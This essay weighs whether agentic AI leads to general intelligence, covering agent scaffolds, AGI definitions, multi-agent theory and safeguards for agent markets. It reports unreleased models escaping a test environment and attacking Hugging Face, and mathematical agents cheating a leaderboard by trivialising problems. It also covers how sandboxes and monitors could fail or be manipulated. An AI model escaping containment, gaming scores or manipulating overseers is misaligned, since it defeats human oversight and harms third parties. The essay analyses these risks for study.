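# Is agentic AI a bridge to artificial general intelligence or a separate path with its own risks?

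## What agentic AI and general intelligence mean, and what the bridge claim says

Agentic AI is artificial intelligence that pursues a goal over many steps, calling software tools and keeping records, with limited human direction of each step. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across cognitive tasks. Some writers hold that developing agentic AI leads to AGI, and that this route avoids some of the dangers. Others think agentic AI is a separate path with its own dangers. Much of the disagreement arises because people define both "agent" and "AGI" in quite different ways.

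### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text (newer ones also handle images). Training sets the network's numerical weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. A model by itself cannot open a file or send an email. The software around it, called the scaffold, does that. The scaffold consists of the standing instructions, the tools, the memory, and the control program that runs the model repeatedly. An agent is a model together with a scaffold that lets it choose and carry out successive actions toward a goal.

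Many developers say "harness" where others say "scaffold." *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses both words. In the report, the harness runs the loop and turns the model's output into actions, and the scaffold adds tools and memory. In its broad sense, "scaffold" covers all of these functions.

In the loop, the agent plans, acts, observes the result, and repeats. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent why the March invoices exceed the bank deposits by $240. The scaffold gives the model a text containing the request, a list of tools with instructions for calling them, and any notes from earlier sessions. The model outputs a short plan and a request, in a fixed format, for the invoice file. The scaffold recognizes the format, opens the file, adds its contents to the text, and runs the model again on the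 longer text. This time the model outputs a request for the bank statement. On the next pass, it outputs a request for a calculation comparing the two lists, which reveals a $240 invoice entered twice. The model then outputs a request to delete the duplicate. A careful developer will have put a checkpoint here, so the scaffold pauses until the bookkeeper approves. Then it deletes the entry, records the deletion, and runs the model again. The loop ends because the model outputs an explanation with no further request.

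The model itself did not change during this process. Everything the agent had found out about the invoices was in the text accumulated since the first step. On long tasks, that text exceeds the model's input limit, and the scaffold has to replace older material with a summary, which is called compaction. *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) describes compaction in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as well as agents that save instructions for their own later use.

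But the scaffold does not account for everything agents can do. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress to the companies that train the models. Those companies now use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards a model for plans and tool calls that work. "Progress in agents" can therefore mean a better model or better software around it.

### Agency and generality come apart

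The loop describes machinery. A definition of agency has to specify what a system must be able to do, whatever its parts. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a position paper from IBM Research, propose "functional agency," which has three conditions:

- The system generates actions, using information from its environment, in the direction of some objective.
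- It represents how actions relate to outcomes.
- When that relationship changes, it adapts its behavior so that its performance holds up or improves.

One can test each of these. For the third, an engineer could make the bookkeeping agent's file tool return an error and see whether the agent looks for a backup copy or keeps repeating the failing call.

Functional agency comes in degrees. A thermostat reacts to temperature, but Miehling and colleagues exclude it because its designers built the physics into it and it never adapts. A self-driving car ranks higher because it models how steering and braking change its position and speed. They rate a language model as adapting to the text of its session but holding only correlations between prompts and responses. Humans rank highest because they can imagine what would have happened had they acted otherwise. The low rating for language models looks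 dated now that companies train them by letting them act and observe results. The definition concerns autonomy in how a system pursues a goal, so a system still counts if a person supplies the goal.

Generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, is a separate matter. Reid and colleagues, for example, list chess engines among the systems that have an agentic loop. A typical engine selects moves in order to win and has an exact model of what each move does. If a programmer changes a rule in that model, the engine's search will produce moves that suit the new rule. But the engine cannot translate a sentence or read an invoice.

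The opposite case is a chatbot without tools. It can give usable answers about tenancy law, the French subjunctive and drug interactions, but it stops after each one, without taking further steps toward a goal or getting results back from the world. This breadth seems to depend little on the agentic loop. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, Schneider finds that agentic systems score only slightly higher than plain generative ones and use much more computing power.

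So if the usual definitions of AGI kept agency and generality separate, whether work on agency produces generality would be a question of fact rather than definition.

### Three definitions of AGI

Few people agree on what AGI is, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* observes. One past proposal, the "coffee test" often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Three more recent definitions matter most here.

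OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms. Its Charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." As the newspaper points out, this definition requires both breadth and autonomy. A chatbot without tools does not meet the autonomy requirement, however many questions it can answer.

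The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave a mathematical definition in 2007. For them intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and they wrote it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ ranges over every environment that a computer program could generate and that gives a bounded reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The chess engine has a high V in a tiny set of environments and a low V elsewhere, so its total is low. Nobody can calculate the sum, because there is no general method for finding K. The formula also doesn't specify a score at which intelligence becomes general.

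ARC Prize, an organization that runs puzzle benchmarks, cares about how efficiently a system acquires new skills, meaning how little experience it needs before it can handle something unfamiliar. A system trained specifically on every existing occupation might satisfy OpenAI's Charter and still do badly by this standard. The newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into an unfamiliar game without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the games test exploration, modeling, goal-setting, and planning and execution, and calls these components of "agentic intelligence."

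All three definitions require agency. OpenAI's wording includes it, Legg and Hutter's sum applies only to something that acts, and a passive system cannot take ARC Prize's test. One version of the bridge claim is therefore trivially true, because if AGI must by definition act on its own, anyone who builds it will have built an agent. The version worth arguing about is that work on agents (longer loops, better memory, training on multi-step tasks) produces the breadth that AGI requires.

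### The bridge claim

In the abstract of *Comprehensive Review of Artificial General Intelligence AGI and Agentic GenAI*, posted in May 2025, the independent researcher Satyadhar Joshi describes agentic AI as a bridge from today's generative AI to AGI, one that offers autonomy "while avoiding some of AGI's unresolved risks."

Joshi repeats the first half of this sentence in the body of the review without arguing for it. The review variously calls agentic AI a practical middle ground, a stepping stone and a crucial bridge, each time with a citation instead of a reason. Joshi comes closest to describing a mechanism in a remark that agent toolkits narrow the gap to AGI by enabling multi-step workflows and tool use. The sources cited for that remark include pages from two vendors, Synechron and Vectara. Joshi's own comparison of paradigms even weighs against the claim. It gives generative AI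 and agentic AI the same task scope, "multiple," and reserves "universal" for AGI. By this comparison, agentic AI has more autonomy than generative AI, high rather than low, but is no more general.

The half about risk has even less support. Joshi never returns to it after the abstract. One list in the review includes "unintended consequences of autonomous actions" under agentic AI, and existential risk and alignment problems under AGI, which may be what Joshi had in mind. But a later passage has a single list of safety concerns for both technologies, including alignment with human values.

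Joshi also cites OpenAI's five-level scale of progress toward AGI, listing the levels in order as conversational AI, competent assistants, autonomous agents, innovating systems and superintelligence. (Press accounts from 2024 call the second level "reasoners" and the fifth "organizations.") The scale fits the bridge claim, but it only orders the expected stages and doesn't explain how a company with working agents gets from the third level to the fourth.

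Joshi's sentence makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The route claim is that developing agentic AI leads to AGI, and the safety claim is that taking this route avoids some of the risks of AGI. Schneider accepts something close to the route claim, calling agentic AI "a major step toward" AGI, but rejects the idea that agents are safer. He writes that agents act on the world directly and work from looser instructions, which makes their behavior more diverse and harder to control.

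Schneider does offer evidence for the route. On the ARC challenge, a set of puzzles that most people find easy, GPT-4o and similar early models scored below 10 percent, and models that reason at length before answering scored far higher. Raising the reasoning effort from none to high improved performance by more than 35 percent. Schneider counts such models as agentic AI, but they need not be agents in the narrower sense, because a model can reason for an hour without using a tool or seeing the result of an action. The scores show that longer computation helped with unfamiliar puzzles, but they don't show that acting in the world did. Schneider also doubts that more computation at the moment of answering is enough, and names limited training data and accumulating errors as remaining obstacles.

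A third position, the separate-path claim, is that agentic AI does not lead to AGI but carries serious risks of its own. This contradicts the route claim outright. It conflicts less directly with the safety claim because of the word "some" in that claim. Agents could avoid certain risks of AGI and add others, and each side would then be right about the risks it considered.

The safety claim is also ambiguous. It could mean that agents are a good place to stop because they are already useful and less dangerous than AGI. Joshi's wording leans this way, although calling agents a bridge implies continuing to AGI. The claim could also mean that an AGI developed from agents would be safer than one built some other way. This reading is more interesting, but it needs an argument that some property of today's agents, such as plans that people can read, would remain in a general intelligence. If AGI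 is dangerous because it is general, developing it from agents would still lead to that danger.

"Bridge" can also mean at least three things, and authors seldom specify which:

- **Agents become general.** Developers keep improving an individual agent until it can do nearly anything a person can. Schneider's "major step" and OpenAI's scale both suggest this.
- **A group of agents is general.** Miehling and colleagues argue that fairly simple agents can gain abilities through interaction that none has alone. General ability that appears this way, in a group with no general member, goes by the name patchwork AGI.
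- **Agents help people build something general.** Here the agents are labor. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gives a small example in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*: the company used its own model to optimize the design of its Jalapeño chip, and for a month engineers ran it without stopping to study every change.

The basis for the safety claim differs in each case. With a single agent, one can at least ask whether its readable plans will stay readable as it improves. With a group, one must also ask this about the messages between members and about behavior that nobody designed into any one of them. When agents are used as builders, the safety claim has almost no basis, because the system they help build may have none of the properties that keep the agents manageable.

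### Has anyone crossed it?

In September 2026 two prominent executives said, more or less, that AGI had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and Brockman told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He added that for him personally "we're there" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he backed off and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In the Stratechery interview before the launch, he had been vaguer about timing, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold."

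Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on September 6 that AGI had arrived. It was his second such announcement of the year, as TechSpot notes in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In March he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, in effect claiming that agents had already led to AGI. In August he told investors that AGI made little sense as a milestone and had already arrived for certain tasks, although intelligence limited to certain tasks is hardly general. Nvidia sold OpenAI the more than 100,000 processors that trained Astra. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called AGI at best a poorly defined marketing term, as the Greek outlet InfoCom recalled in *Η OpenAI παρουσιάζει το Astra ως αφετηρία της εποχής AGI* (2026).

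The AGI Society, which has long promoted research on general intelligence, examined both statements a week after the launch in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and added that no generally accepted test exists. It then compared Astra's results with decades of proposals, from Alan Turing's imitation game to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take eight successes as strong evidence of generality. It also questioned which system the claim concerned. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, published within days of the two statements, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra formalized and verified it. If abilities are spread over several systems, no single system has all of them. Someone who thinks a group of agents can be general will find that objection less troubling.

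The executives did not address whether Astra met a definition of AGI. At its release, it probably did not meet the one in OpenAI's Charter. The model scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step workflows, and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, according to Business Standard. Neither figure directly compares the model with human workers, but both suggest that it did not outperform people at most valuable work, as the Charter's definition requires. Much of that work is also physical.

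Astra does better by ARC Prize's standard. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of ARC-AGI-3's levels, though its score depended heavily on the scaffold. ARC Prize declined to treat this as proof of AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the world. Legg and Hutter's scale can't settle whether Astra is AGI, because it sets no threshold. If AGI must match every human cognitive ability, a single failure is enough to refute the claim that Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*) that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

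Whether a system counts as AGI also depends on whether we judge the model alone or the whole agent. Stratechery's interviewer suggested that real AGI would have to keep learning after training. Brockman replied that whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad of notes is a detail. On his view, an agent that combines a fixed-weight model with good notes can qualify as AGI, but the same agent doing the same work would not qualify if the learning had to happen in the weights.

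Even if Astra counts as AGI under the most generous definition, the route claim would still need support. Astra came from both an enormous training run and several years of work on agents, and its arrival alone does not show which of them produced its breadth. The label also affects how people classify harm. InfoCom reports that in the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models formed groups of hundreds of agents during training, escaped their test environment and attacked the software company Hugging Face. People who think AGI had arrived by then will count the attack among AGI's risks, while those who disagree will count it as a risk of agentic AI and as evidence against the safety claim.

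## The argument that many agents together can be more general than one model

Organizations routinely accomplish things that no member could do alone. Some researchers expect AGI to arrive in the same way, from a group of agents none of which is general on its own. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most formal case in *Position*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that a single model has to compromise between tasks, that a group of specialists avoids this, and that agentic AI is therefore necessary for mastering the full range of real-world tasks. The paper has no experiments, so the claim depends on the derivation.

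### The case for specialists

We can write any input to a learning system as a list of D numbers, or a point in D-dimensional space. Real data fill very little of that space. A photograph of a face may contain millions of numbers, but photographs of the same face under changing light differ in only a few ways. They lie on a thin surface within the space, like a two-dimensional sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room.

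Liao and colleagues assume that all the tasks people care about have this structure. Each of the K tasks has its own surface, with d dimensions (far fewer than D), and its own rule connecting inputs to correct answers.

Training one model on all K tasks means finding a single setting of its weights that minimizes the average loss, a measure of error. If the tasks have different ideal settings, the result is a compromise, which Liao and colleagues call the Average Trap. They estimate the extra loss as

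Σ_k (α_k / 2) · (θ_mono − θ_k)ᵀ H_k (θ_mono − θ_k)

Here θ_mono is the compromise, θ_k is the ideal setting for task k, and α_k is the share of inputs that belong to that task. H_k measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the weights move away from θ_k. Suppose a model has one weight and two equally common tasks. The first task has an ideal of 0 and a curvature of 1, and the second has an ideal of 1 and a curvature of 9. The best compromise is 0.9, close to the ideal for the more sharply curved task. The extra loss is 0.405 on the first task and 0.045 on the second, for an average of 0.225, while two specialists would have no extra loss.

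In a space of D dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighboring training examples takes 2^D times as many examples. Liao and colleagues therefore put the single model's error at about N^(−1/D), where N is the number of training examples. In the agentic system, a router sends each input to the agent for its task. Each agent trains on N/K examples and has to learn only a d-dimensional surface, so its error is about (N/K)^(−1/d). Liao and colleagues then add up the errors of all K agents.

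Take D = 20, d = 4 and K = 10, and set all the constants to 1:

| Training examples | Single model | Ten agents, errors added | Ten agents, errors averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.056 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

With the errors added, the single model has a slightly lower error than the agents at a million examples, the same error at about 1.8 million, and a much higher error at a billion. Halving the single model's error takes about a million times as much data (2^20), while halving the agents' error takes 16 times as much.

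Adding the errors understates the agents' advantage. Each input goes to only one agent, so if the tasks are equally common, the expected error on a random input is the average of the agents' errors. By that measure, the agents are ahead almost from the beginning.

The router can also choose the wrong agent, and Liao and colleagues account for this by multiplying the chance of a wrong choice by its penalty. For a router that is itself a neural network, the chance grows with √(K/N_router), where K is the number of agents and N_router is the number of examples used to train the router. With 100,000 examples and a constant of 1, the router misdirects about 1 percent of inputs among 10 agents and 10 percent among 1,000. A router built from decision trees does better with many agents, because its error grows only with the logarithm of K.

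The paper assumes that each mistake in assigning a task does serious harm. In the basic version, different tasks use unrelated features of the input, so an agent that receives the wrong task has almost nothing to work with. An appendix allows for overlap, with a parameter γ that runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (everything shared). The agents' advantage shrinks as γ rises and disappears at 1.

Liao and colleagues combine these terms and conclude that an intermediate number of agents is ideal, but this doesn't follow from their formula. They label its first term, K·C/N^(1/d), as falling when K increases, but it rises. The routing term also rises, so under the formula, fewer agents are always better. An intermediate number could be ideal if dividing the work more finely made each piece simpler, so that d fell as K grew. That is plausible, but the derivation keeps d fixed.

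### Passing work between agents

Agents usually pass work to each other, so the paper then treats a team as a graph, with arrows showing whose output goes to whom. One agent's error affects the final answer through every path to it, and each step along a path can enlarge or shrink the error. Adding up these effects for all the agents gives a number, C(G), and the team's error is about C(G) · (N/K)^(−1/d).

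In a chain of five agents that each double any error they receive, the first agent's error is 16 times larger by the end, and C(G) is 31. If each agent instead halves the errors it receives, C(G) is just under 2. Liao and colleagues conclude that designers should put a checking agent after a long chain and take a vote before a critical decision. This advice is sensible whether or not teams of agents lead to AGI.

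Their theorem about the superiority of agentic AI requires only that C(G) be finite, which is a very weak condition. Even a team that multiplies errors a thousandfold would satisfy it, although with d = 4 that team would need a trillion times as much data to compensate.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that the agents are given the true division of tasks and the right coordinates for each surface, and that the single model can find neither. The rate N^(−1/D) applies to a learner whose data could lie anywhere in the D-dimensional space, but the paper has already assumed that real data lie only on certain surfaces within it.

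A very simple single learner shows how much this matters. It stores all N examples and answers each new question by copying the answer to the most similar one, without being told how many tasks there are. If the surfaces are well separated, the most similar example will normally be on the correct surface, at a distance of about (N/K)^(−1/d). If correct answers also change smoothly and contain no noise, the learner's error shrinks at the same rate. In the example above, its error would be about 0.056 with a million examples and 0.010 with a billion, exactly the same as for the averaged agents, so the agents no longer have an advantage in the exponent.

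The paper's own formula for transformers, the type of network behind language models, supports the same conclusion. In that formula, the error depends on d, the dimension of the task. But Liao and colleagues replace d with D when they analyze the single model. They thereby assume an answer to the empirical question of whether large models discover the structure of their data.

The Average Trap has a related weakness. The proof requires each task to have one best setting of the weights, at least among nearby settings, but large networks typically have many settings that fit the same data equally well, and some of these may suit several tasks at once. In the step about data, Liao and colleagues assume a model large enough to fit its entire training set, which would leave no training error to trade off between tasks. They reply in an appendix that a conflict remains whenever improving one task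 means worsening another. Researchers do observe such conflicts during training, but this doesn't prove that the fully trained model must compromise between tasks.

Even if dividing the work is better, the division could happen inside a single model. Mixture-of-experts models have a router that sends each piece of input to a few specialized parts of the network. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that these models fit their routing theory and cite the models' success as support for it. They say that agents add independent weights, tools, multi-step reasoning and more flexible connections. But the error rates don't depend on tools or on acting in the world, because an "agent" in this part of the derivation is a function learned from examples.

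Many real teams don't even have independent weights. The agents in OpenAI's recent swarms were mostly copies of one model, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. Copies can have different instructions, tools and notes, but they all share any compromise in the model's weights. The theory better describes a collection of separately trained specialists.

A more basic problem is that the list of K tasks is fixed. If an input belongs to none of them, the router still has to send it to one of the specialists, which, by the paper's own assumption, can use almost nothing in it. Yet Liao and colleagues begin from two definitions of intelligence that emphasize a wide range of environments and the efficient learning of new skills. The theory could at best explain how a group becomes competent at everything on a long list, which might meet the definition of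 AGI in OpenAI's Charter but would not meet ARC Prize's.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind reach a similar conclusion from economics in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that patchwork AGI may arrive before any single agent is general.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that the best available model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialized agents, and then for software that finds the right agent for each job. Common protocols such as Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make it easier for agents to find tools and hand over work. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network remains sparse and general intelligence comes later. If it becomes nearly free, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. They also think a better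 coordinating program could suddenly increase the network's ability without any improvement in the individual agents.

They illustrate this with a financial report. Agent A asks Agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, Agent D runs code to analyze the trends, and Agent A writes the summary. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis although none of its members can. But the members mostly lack tools, and a developer could give one agent the search engine, document reader and ability to run code. The example would be stronger if the agents' models had different abilities, or if the job were too large for any one agent to keep track of.

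The economic argument is more about which systems will do the work than which systems could do it. Businesses might use cheap specialized systems for 99 percent of tasks even if one expensive model could do them all. The economy would then rely on many different systems, even though the first AGI had been a single model.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a test that separates these cases. A network counts as patchwork AGI if it routinely solves problems that no member can solve alone, across a broad enough range of cognitive work. They also accept a weaker version in which people supply some missing abilities, such as physical work, as long as the agents set the objectives and coordinate. The weaker version is easier to meet but harder to interpret, because the people may be contributing much of the generality.

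The paper calls patchwork AGI a hypothesis. RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* goes much further, claiming that a distributed superintelligence already exists because agents collectively have capabilities that no single model has. RAND's summary attributes these agents' power to speed, memory, cheap copying and wide use. Those qualities could make ordinary intelligence very disruptive, but they would not be enough to pass the DeepMind group's test.

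### Safeguards for a market of agents

If AGI might emerge from a network, checking each agent separately is not enough. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: the design of the market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and outside regulation.

Suppose a company wants to sell a data-analysis agent's services in such a market. It registers the agent under a cryptographic identity tied to the company's legal identity. The agent's registered role limits which databases it can open. Before the agent takes a high-stakes job, the company must deposit money, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds the agent malicious or negligent. An automated contract releases payment only after an AI judge accepts the work. If the agent fills a shared database with text that is 95 percent redundant, it pays a high fee,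 because the clutter makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. If trading suddenly and suspiciously accelerates, a circuit breaker slows or stops it.

The whole market would run in a sandbox separated from the open internet, banks and critical infrastructure. Information could enter and leave only through monitored channels. Each agent inside would also have its own sandbox, and authorized people would have a reliable way to stop it. Monitors would look for tightly connected clusters of agents that might be turning into something more capable. Regulators would handle liability, insurance and concentrations of power.

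Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such a system may be easier to govern than a single AGI, since overseers can regulate visible transactions instead of trying to understand one opaque mind. This is a fairly good version of the safety claim, but it applies to a market that someone has deliberately built, and agents already operate on the open internet. They also admit that a market is useful only if it can affect the outside world. Any connection that allows this is also a possible escape route. They add that a highly capable group of agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people meant to approve its actions.

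The four layers also need to fail independently. Tomašev and colleagues consider it an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. But copies tend to share blind spots. If the worker, the AI judge and the monitor all use the same model, one weakness could defeat several layers. Shared blind spots also weaken the claim in Bank Underground's *The gathering swarm* (2025) that distributed AI has no single point of failure because some parts can compensate for others.

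A group of mathematical agents at DeepMind illustrates the problem with incentives. The agents competed to prove theorems, and some discovered they could win by changing the notation so that a problem became trivial. According to Import AI (2026), agents that had been working honestly saw cheaters take over the leaderboard with a fraction of the effort, and many began cheating too. One agent filed bug reports and stopped working in protest, and another complained on the public message board. Tomašev and colleagues had similarly warned that an ordinary market may drive out careful agents because they use more time and computing power. They propose safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but these would help only if the certifier can recognize cheating.

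The Russian technology site iXBT reported on patchwork AGI in *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*. The article attributes the proposal to five DeepMind researchers and names Tomašev and Simon Osindero, who both co-wrote the 2025 paper. It describes three layers of protection (detection, containment and accountability), but the paper has four, so the article may be condensing the paper or describing a later version. According to the article, the researchers acknowledge that the necessary identity system does not yet exist at scale, and that there is no convincing evidence of a network with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence.

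### Is intelligence social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), researchers at Google, argue more broadly in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always been social. They point out that language let people accumulate knowledge across generations, and that writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe could help run a grain accounting system without understanding its economic function. They expect the next great increase in intelligence to come from people and billions of agents working together.

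The historical cases are evidence that groups can greatly exceed individuals, but not that a group can be general when its members aren't. In each case, the members were already generally intelligent, while the members of a patchwork AGI would not be. The accounting system was better than the scribe at keeping track of grain, but it could do far less than the scribe, who could also cook, argue, raise children and learn a new trade.

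Evans and colleagues also found evidence within two individual models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before answering. This reasoning often resembled a conversation among people with different points of view who question and correct each other. After experiments in which they encouraged this pattern, the researchers concluded that it explains the models' advantage on hard problems. They also report that models develop more of it when training rewards only correct answers.

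This is evidence that debate helps with reasoning, but the debate took place inside one model, so it weakens the case for needing many. If training can produce useful debate within a single model, a company may be able to get the benefits of social intelligence without running many agents.

In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model." In *Agent networks*, the governance adviser Neely (2026) quotes the essay's claim that much of the collective intelligence will be in the scaffold's rules, procedures and feedback mechanisms. Neely concludes that if the arrangement of agents makes a system capable, a named person should be accountable for that arrangement, and not just for the models in it.

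Evans and colleagues want institutions to do much of the work of alignment. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. They propose similar roles for agents, including government AI systems that check corporate ones. The comparison has limits, since human institutions depend on people who disagree and can refuse to cooperate. A court whose judge, attorneys and jurors were all copies of one model would have much less of this protection.

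### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most famous success of an AI team so far is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit. About 10,000 agents found the proof in roughly 88 hours. OpenAI had first run nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

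The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) while solving Navier–Stokes, according to OpenAI figures that the blogger Willison quotes. That is 270 messages per agent, or about three an hour, and roughly 48,000 tokens for each message. So the agents seem to have done a lot of work on their own between messages. The figures don't measure how valuable the messages were, since a single good idea can save thousands of hours.

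The organization of the agents, the model, the computing power and the initial mathematical idea may all have contributed to OpenAI's math solution. OpenAI ran its stronger internal model and spent millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown, who leads much of the company's public discussion of multi-agent AI, gave most of the credit to the model and said, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." He also had no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not paid to test this.

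Brown's estimate is an informed opinion, not a measurement. His employer has a commercial interest in the quality of its models, although it also sells multi-agent systems. Still, he was playing down technology he had worked on, which makes his remark more persuasive.

The origin of the mathematical approach is disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using AI to work on closely related problems. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs, and Buckmaster alleged that the company had adopted it after learning of their progress. OpenAI denied this and said its model had solved the Euler problem independently by very different means. If the approach came from outside OpenAI, it can't be credited to the model or to how the agents were organized.

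Buckmaster also wrote that one mathematician and a language model could now do the pair's work in a month, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*. The comparison is loose because the problem was different and the work involved expert human guidance, but it does show that a strong model can contribute to mathematics at this level without thousands of copies working together.

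Knowing exactly how to divide credit for the proof would not settle whether the system is general. The proof is a remarkable result in one field, and a system capable of deep work in mathematics may still fail at many ordinary tasks. More relevant evidence that agentic AI is a bridge to general intelligence would be a team of agents handling kinds of work that none of its members can handle alone.

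### Do teams add ability or speed?

The cleanest experiment would run the same model as a single agent and as a team, with the same tools and the same total amount of computing. Without this control, a team may win only because it generated more text. Repeated attempts could also explain a team's advantage, because ten agents get ten chances to find an answer even if they never communicate.

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, as Understanding AI describes them, most of the benefit came from going from one agent to 10. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer to work, so the advantage of the extra agents was speed.

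Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has tried to estimate the waste. He uses a parameter from economics, λ, that describes how well people can divide a task. If λ is 1, ten workers make progress ten times as fast as one. If λ is below 1, they get in each other's way. Ord estimates a λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for human teams. If this range held for 10,000 agents, they would work between 100 and 630 times as fast as one.

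The futurist Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is more pessimistic about ability. He finds that adding agents solves problems faster, but that success on harder problems rises at best logarithmically with the number of agents. With logarithmic growth, each tenfold increase brings the same gain. If going from 10 agents to 100 adds five points to a score, going from 100 to 1,000 adds another five, at ten times the expense. Naam acknowledges that the data are thin, and the pattern could change as companies get better at training agents to cooperate.

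But some evidence favors teams. In September 2026, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley compared several kinds of teams with individual agents. Understanding AI reports that the teams scored higher on some benchmarks even when the individuals had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only a team ever reached the end. Teams helped most on long tasks where progress could be checked along the way.

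This is the best available evidence that a team can have an ability its members lack. But it covers only a few tasks, and one task that a single agent did not solve shows little breadth. The single agent might have failed because the task required an ability that only a group could provide, or because its scaffold handled a long record badly. The second explanation would suggest improving the agent's memory before adding more agents.

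In practice, speed and ability are hard to separate. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would need about 41 years to generate the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's team used. It would also have to summarize its work thousands of times to stay within its input limit, and could lose important details each time. Even if one agent could do the same work in principle, it would take too long to test, and a team that finishes in four days is far more useful.

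### Who should organize the agents?

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that teams of agents often fail. According to the research they cite, the main causes are poor system design, agents working at cross-purposes and inadequate checking, and language models also have trouble with coordination that requires working out what others know or intend. More agents also create more handovers, each of which can go wrong. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of success, the job succeeds only about 36 percent of the time.

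Liao and colleagues reply that these teams were badly arranged. This is possible, but they need some way to identify a bad arrangement before it fails. Otherwise they can attribute any result to the quality of the design after the fact. C(G) could in principle provide such a test, but someone would have to measure it for real teams and show that it predicts which ones fail, which the paper doesn't attempt.

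They propose that people develop better arrangements of agents, or methods that find them automatically. Recent experience favors training the model to organize itself. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, a management teacher admits expecting groups of agents to need careful human design, much like a company, but newer models turned out to be able to learn how to do this design too.

OpenAI's work fits that account. Brown says the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to work toward goals together. This was difficult because earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and incoming messages disrupted their work. In 2025, the agent teams that the company presented still had a fixed hierarchy. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's newer agents create their own structure for each task.

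If a model has learned to divide work, request help and combine the results, its ability to organize is in its weights, which makes it harder to tell whether a team's success comes from its organization or from the model. A team of copies may still do more than any one copy could, but its success then depends on the same kind of large training effort that produces a more capable individual model.

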